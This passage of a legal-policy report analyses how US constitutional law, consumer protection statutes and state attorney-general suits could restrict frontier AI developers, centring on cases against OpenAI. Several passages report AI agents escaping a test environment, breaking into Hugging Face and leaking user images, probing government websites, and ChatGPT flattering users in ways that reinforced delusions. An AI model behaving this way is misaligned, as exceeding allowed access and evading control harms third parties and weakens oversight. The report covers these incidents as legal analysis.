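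The Court reasoned that an agency has to decide where to spend its limited staff and money, which cases it can win and which problems are most urgent, and that judges are poorly placed to make those choices. An agency that declines to act also isn't using its power against anyone, so people have less need of a court's protection. The disadvantage is that an agency can neglect a serious danger, for political reasons or through inattention, without having to defend its inaction in court.

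Congress can overcome the presumption by writing a statute that tells an agency when it must enforce. The Court also left open possible review where an agency wrongly believes it has no jurisdiction or adopts a policy so extreme that it amounts to abandoning its legal duties. Neither exception would help much against the FTC, which is investigating and whose statute lets it decide whether a case would serve the public interest.

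The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would have the same problem, because its use is optional. If the Commerce secretary refused to halt a dangerous model, advocates would probably have no case. They would have a better chance if Congress required the secretary to investigate and publish a decision, with reasons, whenever an assessor reported an imminent catastrophic risk.

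## Which constitutional and administrative-law objections could defeat AI safety rules?

A developer can ask a court to strike down a safety rule on the grounds that it violates free speech, burdens interstate commerce, is too vague to follow, or exceeds the powers of the agency that issued it. How well these arguments work depends on what the rule requires. A duty to report an incident to the government is the easiest to defend. A duty to publish opinions about risk is harder, and so is an order not to train or release a model, especially if the order comes from a single state or from an agency without clear authority.

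### When can a government make a company publish something?

The First Amendment limits laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them, and it protects companies too. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use for required disclosures:

- Strict scrutiny is the default for laws that dictate what someone says. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses.
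- The *Central Hudson* test, a form of intermediate scrutiny, applies to commercial speech, which is roughly speech connected with a sale. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test is the easiest to pass. It covers commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", as long as they reasonably relate to a substantial government interest and don't burden the company unduly.

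The 1985 *Zauderer* case concerned a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs.

Courts used to apply *Zauderer* to most factual disclosures by businesses. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), however, the Supreme Court refused to apply it to abortion notices that California required in pregnancy centres, because the subject was controversial. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, went further in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). It blocked a law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation, but suggested that the state could require them to disclose their existing policies. In another 2024 case, it blocked a duty to report how online services might expose children to harmful content. It applied strict scrutiny in both cases because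 the reports required opinions on sensitive subjects.

The closest precedent for safety frameworks now comes from climate law. On 9 November 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a divided Ninth Circuit panel let California make large companies report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court compared the emissions figures to product warnings for investors, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). But it found that a separate duty to report on climate-related financial risk was probably unconstitutional. Those reports required predictions about uncertain events, such as future lawsuits, and value judgements on a politically contested subject, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

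California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose both information about their own operations and predictions about risk. They must describe the tests they ran and the safeguards they use, much as a company would file an emissions report. They must also summarize the risk that a model will cause a catastrophe, as the state defines it, which is a prediction on a subject that has become political.

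California could answer that the developer is assessing its own product, that customers care whether the product is dangerous, and that the developer may conclude that the risk is negligible. This answer is good for released models but weaker for models that only the developer's staff use, because nobody is buying them.

Business groups in the climate case also argued that the state could rely on anti-fraud laws or publish the information itself, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025). A developer could make the same argument, but a state cannot publish test results it doesn't have. The November ruling is preliminary and doesn't bind courts in New York or Illinois.

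Incident reports are safer from First Amendment challenges because they mostly describe events that have already happened, and they go to officials instead of the public. Governments require similar reports about plane crashes and workplace deaths. Confidentiality doesn't remove the risk entirely, though, because California would also have kept the blocked reports on children's safety confidential. So SB 53's summaries of risks from internal use, though confidential, are more open to challenge than its incident reports because they contain the developer's assessments.

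An appeals court may soon rule on an AI disclosure law. On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013, California's law on training data summaries, and xAI is appealing. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare AI models. But he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer*, left open whether the law demands too much, and wrote that xAI might still win later in the case.

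In its response to the appeal, California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech" (quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse Bernal's decision, and the court had not published a ruling by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling for xAI could undermine the disclosure duties in all three state frontier laws. Advocates who support AB 2013 told Transformer they thought California would probably win.

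### Is releasing a model a form of speech?

An order not to release a model raises the separate First Amendment question of whether the model counts as speech. In the best-known precedent, from the 1990s, the government required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein in 1999 because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so *Bernstein* isn't binding.

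Two other appeals courts soon agreed that code can be speech, but accepted that the government may regulate what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), one of them upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply these cases to a licensing system for AI models and to secrecy rules for AI research. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but not model weights, which are instructions to a machine. They also expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model's help, but not to give the model its own speech rights.

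If a court treated a model as speech, a licence requirement would be a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens. Mark and Scher think a licensing system could survive if it had clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and if the government had to justify each refusal. A rule that targeted what a model can do would face only intermediate scrutiny, but a court might apply strict scrutiny if the rule targeted particular text, such as instructions for a biological weapon.

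Mark and Scher think the government could pass even that test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups to resolve conflicts peacefully, without requiring proof that the groups were planning an imminent attack. But they concede that some judges may find the danger of losing control of a model too abstract.

Banning the publication of AI research would be harder to defend. Under the standard from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, the government would have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979, a judge did stop a magazine from publishing an article on hydrogen bomb design, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

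Mark and Scher may be too confident about weights. A ban on distributing a film would restrict speech, even though nobody reads the raw data in the film file either. A language model's main function is to produce text, so a developer could argue that officials who decide which models people may use also decide what people may read and write. Mark and Scher acknowledge that mandatory safety training might also change a model's answers on unrelated subjects.

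This free-speech argument is strongest against a ban on publishing weights, because such a ban stops the public from studying and using them. An order to stop training is easier to defend, because training is mostly private computation, although stopping it prevents later speech. The argument has little force against an order to keep agents out of other companies' computers, because breaking into a computer is conduct rather than speech.

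### Can one state regulate a national industry?

The dormant Commerce Clause is a limit on how much states may interfere with interstate commerce, which courts infer from Congress's power to regulate it. A state law that favours local businesses over out-of-state ones is almost always invalid. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats both alike is valid unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

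The Supreme Court made such challenges harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small enclosures. Farmers in other states bore most of the compliance costs because they produced nearly all the pork sold in California. The Court upheld the ban and rejected a near-automatic rule against state laws that affect business practices elsewhere. But four justices would have let the producers try to prove that the costs were excessive, so the *Pike* test still matters.

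The disclosure and reporting duties in the three state frontier laws should pass easily, because they treat in-state and out-of-state developers alike and cost little to meet.

A state ban on releasing a dangerous model is harder to judge. *Ross* suggests that California could ban the model's sale to Californians. But a developer that publishes weights on the internet cannot easily keep them out of one state, so the ban might in practice cover the whole country. A court would then have to weigh that burden against the state's interest in preventing a disaster.

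A California order not to train a model in Texas would be the most vulnerable. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit struck down part of a California law that required residents who resold artworks to pay the artist a royalty, even on sales outside the state. A developer with headquarters in San Francisco and a data centre in Texas could rely on that case, though California could reply that the training decisions were made in San Francisco.

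Only state laws face this objection. Congress could remove it by clearly authorising states to regulate frontier models, but a clause that merely spares state laws from preemption might not be clear enough.

### Fair notice and a fair hearing

The Constitution's due process clauses require a law to give fair notice of what it prohibits and to limit arbitrary enforcement. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said that courts should tolerate more vagueness in civil rules for businesses, which can consult lawyers and ask regulators for guidance, than in criminal laws or laws that restrict speech.

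xAI has made this objection to AB 2013 as well. It argues that the law doesn't explain which systems and datasets it covers or how much detail a summary needs, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. SB 53 is a harder target. Its thresholds are numbers, it lists the topics that a framework must cover, and it excuses statements about risk that were reasonable and that the company made in good faith.

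The incident rules are less precise. A developer might honestly not know whether a model's deception demonstrates "materially increased" catastrophic risk. But a court would probably read those words narrowly before it would strike down the reporting duty. California apparently read them that way after the Hugging Face intrusion.

A ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable risk", like the one in SB 1047, would probably survive a vagueness challenge as a civil rule, because negligence law has long judged conduct by whether it is reasonable. A criminal version would be more vulnerable. An order that identifies a particular model and the conduct its developer must stop gives much clearer notice than a general ban.

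Such an order also needs a fair procedure. Mark and Scher expect a court to require a hearing before the government takes away a developer's licence, except in an emergency. In 1908, for example, the Supreme Court let Chicago seize spoiled food before giving the owner a hearing. The FRONTIER Act similarly makes a hearing available after a provisional order.

### Does the agency have the power?

For forty years, courts generally deferred to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

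Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear authorisation from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from relying on its authority over power plant emissions to shift electricity generation away from coal.

An agency that relied on existing law to halt a model would face both obstacles. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency currently has the authority to license frontier models, and consider the Defense Production Act a risky basis for licensing. A duty to report to the government would have a better chance under that act, but a duty to publish a safety framework would probably need a new statute.

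The FRONTIER Act's explicit emergency power would solve most of this problem. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a judge would decide what it means. Congress could instead tell the Commerce Department to define the phrase, since *Loper Bright* still requires courts to respect powers that Congress expressly delegates.

*Loper Bright* doesn't apply to state agencies, but states have their own limits on agency power. In 1987 New York's highest court struck down smoking restrictions issued by a state health council because the legislature had not authorized the council to make that policy choice. New York's new AI office could face a similar challenge if it moved from requiring reports to restricting models.

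### Which rules are most exposed?

| Objection | Publish a safety framework | Report an incident to the government | Obey an order not to train or release a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Amendment | High for opinions about risk, lower for facts about tests and safeguards | Low, because the report is mostly factual and isn't public | High for openly published weights, lower for training |
| Dormant Commerce Clause (state rules only) | Low, because one document can serve every state | Low, because the burden is small | High if a state tries to stop training elsewhere, moderate for a ban on release within the state |
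| Vagueness | Low if the law lists the required topics | Moderate if the developer must judge whether a near miss raised catastrophic risk | Low for an order about a named model, higher for a general criminal ban |
| Limits on federal agencies | High without a new statute | Moderate, because some existing laws allow officials to collect information | Very high without a new statute, low if Congress grants the power explicitly |

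### How drafting can reduce the risk

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts instead of judgements, to tie disclosures to AI products, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. A law could require a developer to publish which tests it ran, what the model did and which safeguards it added. But the public would learn less about how the developer interprets the results.

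Legislators should also collect evidence that a disclosure rule will work. In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit relied on studies showing that mandatory reporting of companies' own emissions had cut those emissions by about 7% to 8%. It rejected California's claim that the laws were needed to prevent misleading statements, because the state had not shown that such statements were common.

The evidence for AI rules is stronger than it was in September 2025, when Mark and Scher wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. A government lawyer can now cite real break-ins by AI agents, although these fall far short of a catastrophe.

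Legislators can also limit the damage from losing in court by including a severability clause, which directs courts to keep the rest of a law if they strike down one part. In the climate case, a lower court still has to decide whether the law's surviving emissions rules can stand without the part that the Ninth Circuit found probably unconstitutional.

For a licensing system, Mark and Scher recommend that Congress grant the power explicitly, include the procedural safeguards for prior restraints, and specify when a developer becomes legally entitled to a licence. Licences should expire unless renewed, so that developers don't acquire a permanent right to them. Mark (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, an online summary of the paper, calls the analysis a starting point because the project was outside the supervising team's expertise. The paper also leaves out the Commerce Clause, vagueness and compelled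 disclosure, so it covers little of the main risks to the existing state laws.

Mark and Scher think slow rulemaking is the largest obstacle to licensing. White House reviews and public comments can take up to 240 days for a major rule, even if the comment period lasts only 60 days and not counting the time needed to write the rule. That is already longer than the FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline, so they want Congress to exempt AI rules from White House review and public comment.

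Letting an agency skip public comment would make its rules faster to issue but perhaps harder to defend. Courts can still strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important problem or failed to explain its decision. Public comments help the agency find such problems before a developer raises them in court. Congress could instead let the agency issue urgent rules immediately, take comments afterwards and replace those rules within a fixed period.

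## What can a state attorney general do without a new AI law?

A state attorney general can investigate a frontier developer, sue it for deceiving or endangering the public, and ask a judge to order changes, all under laws written before modern AI existed. At least ten states had sued OpenAI this way by early December 2026. Most of their claims concern harm to people who use ChatGPT. Some concern how OpenAI develops and tests its models, and no court has yet decided whether the older laws cover those practices.

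### Suing without an injury

An attorney general generally doesn't need to have been harmed to sue under a consumer protection statute, because the legislature has given the office the job of enforcing it. To sue under Florida's statute, the attorney general has to investigate and decide that the case serves the public interest, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI. The state asserts the same wide discretion over judge-made claims such as negligence. States usually file these cases in their own courts, where federal rules on standing don't apply.

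Public nuisance works similarly. A private person who sues over a blocked road normally has to show an injury different from everyone else's, but the attorney general doesn't, because the right to use the road belongs to the public, which the state represents.

A state, like the FTC, can also get temporary orders more easily, because judges in many states presume irreparable harm when the government enforces a statute that provides for injunctions. These orders can restrict a company's basic business model. In 2020, with the help of this presumption, California got a judge to order Uber and Lyft to stop treating their drivers as independent contractors while the state's case continued. An appeals court upheld the order, although voters changed the underlying law two weeks later.

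Most attorneys general can also demand documents before they sue. None of this requires a statute that mentions AI. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, writes in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that "No law has an AI exemption."

### What the state has to prove

Many state consumer protection laws borrow from the federal ban that the FTC enforces, but the details differ. Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act prohibits three kinds of conduct:

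- A deceptive practice is one likely to mislead reasonable consumers, much as under the federal test, to their detriment.
- An unfair practice goes against settled public policy and is also unethical, oppressive or seriously harmful to consumers.
- An unconscionable practice, on the definition Florida cites from contract law, leaves the consumer without a meaningful choice and imposes terms that unreasonably favour the company.

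The conduct must also take place in "trade or commerce", a requirement that is important for unreleased models. To collect civil penalties, Florida must show that the violation was wilful, but it doesn't have to prove that the company knew its conduct was unfair or deceptive, only that it should have known.

A public nuisance generally requires a significant and unreasonable interference with a public right. Florida cites a looser definition that covers any annoyance to the community or harm to public health. The usual remedy is abatement, an order to end the nuisance or pay for ending it.

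Courts disagree about whether a company can create a public nuisance by selling a product. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous, and the companies later settled for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, because it thought nuisance law should not govern the making and selling of lawful products. A nuisance claim against an AI developer might therefore succeed in some states and fail in others.

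### Florida's case against OpenAI and Sam Altman

Florida sued five OpenAI entities and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman on 1 June 2026 in a state court in rural Highlands County. Lawyers from the private firm Keller Postman signed the complaint alongside the state's lawyers.

Four of the complaint's ten counts allege violations of the consumer protection statute: unfair practices, unconscionable practices, deceptive practices, and collecting children's data without the parental consent that federal privacy rules require. Five others allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, and fraudulent misrepresentation, and the tenth alleges public nuisance. Florida says Altman personally directed the conduct, so it names him as a defendant in every count except fraudulent misrepresentation.

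Nearly all of Florida's case against OpenAI concerns people who use ChatGPT. The state alleges that the chatbot encouraged suicide, gave advice to mass shooters and fostered dependence in teenagers, and that OpenAI advertised it as safe. Florida is seeking penalties and damages, and wants OpenAI to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and to stop collecting data from children under 13 without notice and consent.

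The complaint covers some of OpenAI's development work, but mainly as evidence that a product on sale was unsafe. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before a Google release and replaced months of testing with a single week. It alleges that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. It also alleges that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on controlling advanced AI, then provided only 1% to 2%. The state did not ask the court to halt development of new models.

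The parties then spent the summer disputing which court should hear the case. Florida had tried to keep it out of federal court by disclaiming all federal claims and using the children's privacy rules only as a standard for what is unfair under state law. By July it was nevertheless before federal judge Aileen Cannon (Breckenridge 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). The state asked for its return, and in mid-September a federal judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). That ruling took over three months to get and did not settle whether OpenAI broke the law. It appears to be the only significant ruling so far in any of the states' cases against OpenAI.

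### The request to stop new models

On 28 September Florida asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The request concerning minors follows from the June complaint, but the one concerning model development is new and reflects events over the summer.

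Walker and Lotz report that the motion relies on the Hugging Face intrusion, attempted hacks of American government websites and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) adds that some of these incidents occurred without OpenAI's knowledge. This helps the state, because a company that doesn't know what its agents are doing can't easily argue that it can supervise them alone.

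The meaning of "third-party guardrail" is less clear. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describes independent guardrails, while *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* (Downing, 2026) refers to third-party approval. OpenAI could satisfy the first by buying monitoring software from another company, whereas the second would give an outsider a veto. A judge would have to choose between them and then spell out what OpenAI must do, since courts don't enforce vague injunctions.

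A temporary injunction also normally protects the plaintiff's ability to get what it is asking for at trial. OpenAI could object that Florida's complaint never sought a limit on development, so the state can't get a temporary one. Florida could respond by amending its complaint or by pointing to its nuisance count, which asks the court to "halt the threat of future harm".

OpenAI replied publicly that AI safety starts with what companies do themselves. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said it wanted to work with states on policies that apply to the whole industry and "not just one company". This is a fair criticism of lawsuits as a way to regulate AI, since an injunction against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic, Google or xAI. But it would not usually protect OpenAI in court, because a company can't usually escape liability by showing that its competitors behave the same way.

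No ruling on the motion appears to have followed by early December, more than two months after Florida filed it.

### The eight states and California

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) describes the suits as a coordinated bipartisan effort, though all the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans. The attorneys general allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being overly agreeable and simulating compassion, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others.

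Campbell (2026) reports in *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* that the suits also cover OpenAI's problems with rogue agents. Fortune put that part of the case in its headline, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

Some of the states want to go further and restrict the development of self-improving models, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, unless OpenAI can meet the burden of proving that the models are aligned with human values. Researchers have no accepted test for alignment, so such an order could amount to an indefinite ban. A judge would probably want a more measurable condition, such as a named set of evaluations by an outside body.

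OpenAI answered the claims about children by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Those measures don't address the claims about agents or self-improvement.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal inquiry into the Hugging Face incident and served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

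California's suit is the most direct challenge to development itself. The state alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the case, calls the company's work "unsafe experiments" and objects to making the public pay to protect itself from them.

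| Action | Harm to users | Development and testing | Rulings by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's complaint, 1 June | Suicide, violence, dependence, children's data, false claims of safety | Rushed testing of models that OpenAI then released | Federal judge returned the case to state court |
| Florida's motion, 28 September | Minors' access to ChatGPT | New models without third-party guardrails | None reported |
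| Eight states' suits, 14 October | Delusions, medical advice, self-harm, violence | Rogue agents; in some suits, self-improving models | None reported |
| California's suit, 16 November | Misleading the public about safety | Developing and testing models without adequate safeguards | None reported |

### How the penalties add up

Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, which is a hundredth of the maximum for one violation of California's SB 53. But a consumer protection case can involve a very large number of violations, depending on what the court counts. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, including tens of thousands under 13. With round numbers of that order, the maximum penalty varies enormously:

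| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each misleading advertisement | 50 | $500,000 |
| Each child whose data OpenAI collected without consent | 20,000 | $200 million |
| Each user who received a misleading assurance of safety | 1,000,000 | $10 billion |

Judges rarely impose the maximum in cases with counts this high, and the Constitution forbids excessive fines. A case about pelvic mesh implants is a better guide to likely penalties than the maximum. In 2020 a California judge found that Johnson & Johnson's misleading marketing had involved about 275,000 violations and set the penalty at $1,250 for each, half the statutory maximum, for a total of $344 million. An appeals court reduced it to $302 million because the state had not proved what the company's sales staff said to doctors.

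Per-violation penalties add up to much more for claims about users than for claims about development. If a court treated each break-in by an OpenAI agent as a violation, even 100 of them would cost the company at most $1 million in Florida. A state could reach a large penalty only by counting the customers who heard a false promise about testing. For claims about development, the injunction is therefore a more serious threat than the penalty.

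The states' cases against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, are the nearest comparison. Forty-two attorneys general took part in litigation against the company in 2023, over four times as many as have sued OpenAI. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* credits the states' consumer protection approach with winning $942 million from Meta. That is about two days of Meta's 2024 revenue. Texas alone obtained $1.4 billion from Meta in a 2024 settlement over facial recognition, but it relied heavily on a specific law against collecting biometric data without consent.

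A developer might add parental controls to avoid paying sums on this scale, but it probably wouldn't slow down its research if it expected a new model to earn many times as much. A settlement can do more than a fine, because a company may accept restrictions that a court would hesitate to impose. In 1998 the large tobacco companies agreed with 46 states to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising, and to pay more than $200 billion over 25 years. But by then they were facing claims from nearly every state.

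### Does consumer law reach research before release?

Florida's statute applies to "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing a good, service or other thing of value. Training a model that nobody outside the company can use isn't obviously any of these. Some other states' laws look even narrower. Iowa's and Arizona's cover practices in connection with the sale or advertisement of merchandise, and Kansas's covers consumer transactions.

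A state can try to connect the research to a sale in several ways. The most reliable is to allege deception, because a false assurance about secure testing is part of OpenAI's marketing even though the tests themselves are not. As in an FTC case, though, OpenAI might be able to comply just by withdrawing the assurance.

Research can also fall under consumer law when it injures existing customers. OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images that ChatGPT users had entrusted to a commercial service. Florida also alleges that OpenAI trains its models on users' conversations by default, which makes customers part of the development process. A judge might accept this argument for specific practices, such as exposing customer data to agents under test, but it would be a stretch to apply it to all of a company's research.

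States would have a harder time bringing a case over the harm to Hugging Face, because it was harmed as the target of an intrusion rather than as an OpenAI customer. A court could reasonably ask how an intrusion into another technology company relates to consumer protection.

California has fewer problems because its Unfair Competition Law prohibits any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, even if it doesn't involve a sale to a consumer. The ban on unlawful practices also lets the state treat a violation of almost any other law as unfair competition. If OpenAI's testing violated a computer crime statute or a privacy law, California could bring a civil case based on that violation, but it would still have to prove each element of the underlying law, including any requirement of intent.

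A public nuisance claim does not require commerce, since a factory can create a nuisance before it has sold anything. But the state must show interference with a public right. Breaking into one company's servers mostly violates that company's private rights. A pattern of intrusions into hospitals, government websites and other services that people depend on would look more like interference with public safety. Courts generally require future harm to be highly probable, not just grave, which makes it hard to base a nuisance claim on catastrophic risk.

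### Can a Florida judge restrict work in California?

A court first needs authority over the defendant. All five OpenAI entities in Florida's case are Delaware companies based in San Francisco, so courts in Delaware and California can generally hear any claim against them. A Florida court can hear only claims that arise from or relate to what they do in Florida. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Ford v. Montana* (2021) that these include claims over injuries from a product that a company regularly sells in the state, even if it sold the particular item elsewhere. Florida's claims about ChatGPT users easily qualify. A claim about a prototype that stayed in OpenAI's data centres and attacked a company in another state has a much weaker link to Florida.

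A court with authority over a company can sometimes control what it does elsewhere. In 1931 the Supreme Court ordered New York City to stop dumping rubbish in the ocean because it was washing up on New Jersey's beaches, and said that where the dumping took place made no difference. But the harm was clearly reaching New Jersey, and Florida would need similar evidence that unsafe training in California or Texas was injuring Floridians or was about to.

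States are also limited in using their own laws to control lawful conduct in other states. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), which concerned undisclosed repairs to new cars, the Supreme Court said that Alabama could not punish BMW in order to change practices that were legal in other states. Training a frontier model is legal in California, so OpenAI would rely on both this case and the Commerce Clause objection to state orders that reach outside the state.

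A narrower order would avoid most of these problems. The Florida court could forbid OpenAI from offering new models to Floridians until an independent body had checked them. Florida has over 23 million residents, so the order would give OpenAI a strong commercial reason to accept the checks everywhere. The order would not cover models that OpenAI used only internally.

California again has a stronger position than Florida because OpenAI has its headquarters there and its managers presumably make many of the relevant decisions there. Florida was the first to ask a court to order a developer to change how it trains models, but if a court ever issues such an order, it is more likely to be in California.

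### Do a company's own warnings count against it?

Frontier developers have warned about their own technology more openly than most industries, and Florida has used those warnings in its case against OpenAI. The complaint quotes a 2015 interview in which Altman said AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, and a 2023 OpenAI report conceding that its model might give advice on committing crimes. The September motion also uses OpenAI's safety warnings as evidence, according to Downing. Perry (2026) reports in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* that the attorney general, James Uthmeier, says the company has admitted it can't regulate its own technology.

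Courts generally allow a party to use its opponent's statements as evidence. A state could use OpenAI's statements to help prove that the company knew about the danger, which matters for wilfulness and gross negligence. The statements also make it awkward for OpenAI to call the state's concerns far-fetched.

But knowing about a risk doesn't mean a developer handled it unreasonably. A surgeon who warns a patient that an operation may be fatal hasn't admitted to performing it badly. To prove negligence, Florida still has to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and show that OpenAI didn't take it. A remark about the end of the world isn't evidence, for example, that a test environment had an open internet connection.

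Specific internal warnings are far more damaging. If an engineer reported that agents could get out of a test and a manager continued anyway, the report would be evidence of both the danger and the failure to act. OpenAI staff opened a security incident four days before the attack on Hugging Face began, so the records from that week could matter more than anything Altman has said in interviews. States can subpoena such records or obtain them during a lawsuit.

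If courts treated every warning an AI developer published as proof of liability, lawyers would advise developers to stop publishing them, and the public would lose information that the state frontier laws are meant to produce. Judges can reduce this problem by treating a warning as evidence that the developer knew of a risk, while requiring separate proof that it was careless. Evidence law already treats repairs similarly. In Florida, for example, a plaintiff usually can't use safety measures that a company took after an accident to prove that it was negligent, so that companies aren't afraid to make improvements.

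### Did Florida cause OpenAI's training pause?

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models before Florida filed its motion. On Friday 25 September, the company disclosed that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported the next day that the company had decided to pause within hours of the disclosure. Florida filed on Monday 28 September. Some coverage of the motion mentions the pause only towards the end, as a recent development, so readers could easily mistake it for a response to the motion.

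The motion therefore can't have caused the pause, unless OpenAI knew it was coming, and nothing public suggests that. The incidents are a much better explanation. OpenAI had also halted development in July after the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Condon. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. That was probably the July pause, since Condon counts September's as the second in three months.

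Legal pressure may still have contributed to the pause. Florida's June lawsuit was already under way, and lawmakers and technical experts were calling for a slowdown, which gave the company an obvious reason to show restraint before a judge or legislator demanded it. But nobody has produced evidence that separates this motive from ordinary alarm about agents on government websites, so advocates shouldn't credit the pause to litigation.

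The pause may have made Florida's motion harder to win. OpenAI can argue that there is no emergency for the court to address because it has already stopped. Florida can answer that OpenAI could end a voluntary pause whenever it chose, and courts are usually suspicious of defendants who stop a practice just as a case reaches a judge. Uthmeier made a version of this argument publicly, saying that Altman could join the state's request if he meant what he had said about slowing down.

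OpenAI said in September that it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. It has since resumed frontier training, with tighter security and no internet access for models in training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. These changes are sensible and similar to what a state might have asked for. But OpenAI made them voluntarily and can drop them whenever it likes, whereas it would need a judge's permission to depart from the same terms in an injunction.

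## Can advocacy groups ask a court to stop development?

Advocacy groups can ask a court to stop AI development, but they first have to show they have the right to sue. No American court appears to have granted such a request. The most ambitious attempt began on 12 November 2026, when four nonprofits asked a San Francisco judge to stop five leading developers from building anything more capable than what they already had. The judge appears not to have ruled by early December.

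### What the four groups are asking for

The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Alliance for Secure AI, the consumer group Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online. They are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in state court. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the groups want an injunction that would bar each company from developing or deploying systems more capable than its best system on the day of the filing. The injunction would also bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. Existing products could stay on sale.

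Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement of AI systems
- developing artificial general intelligence (AI that at least matches people at most mental tasks) or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
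- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

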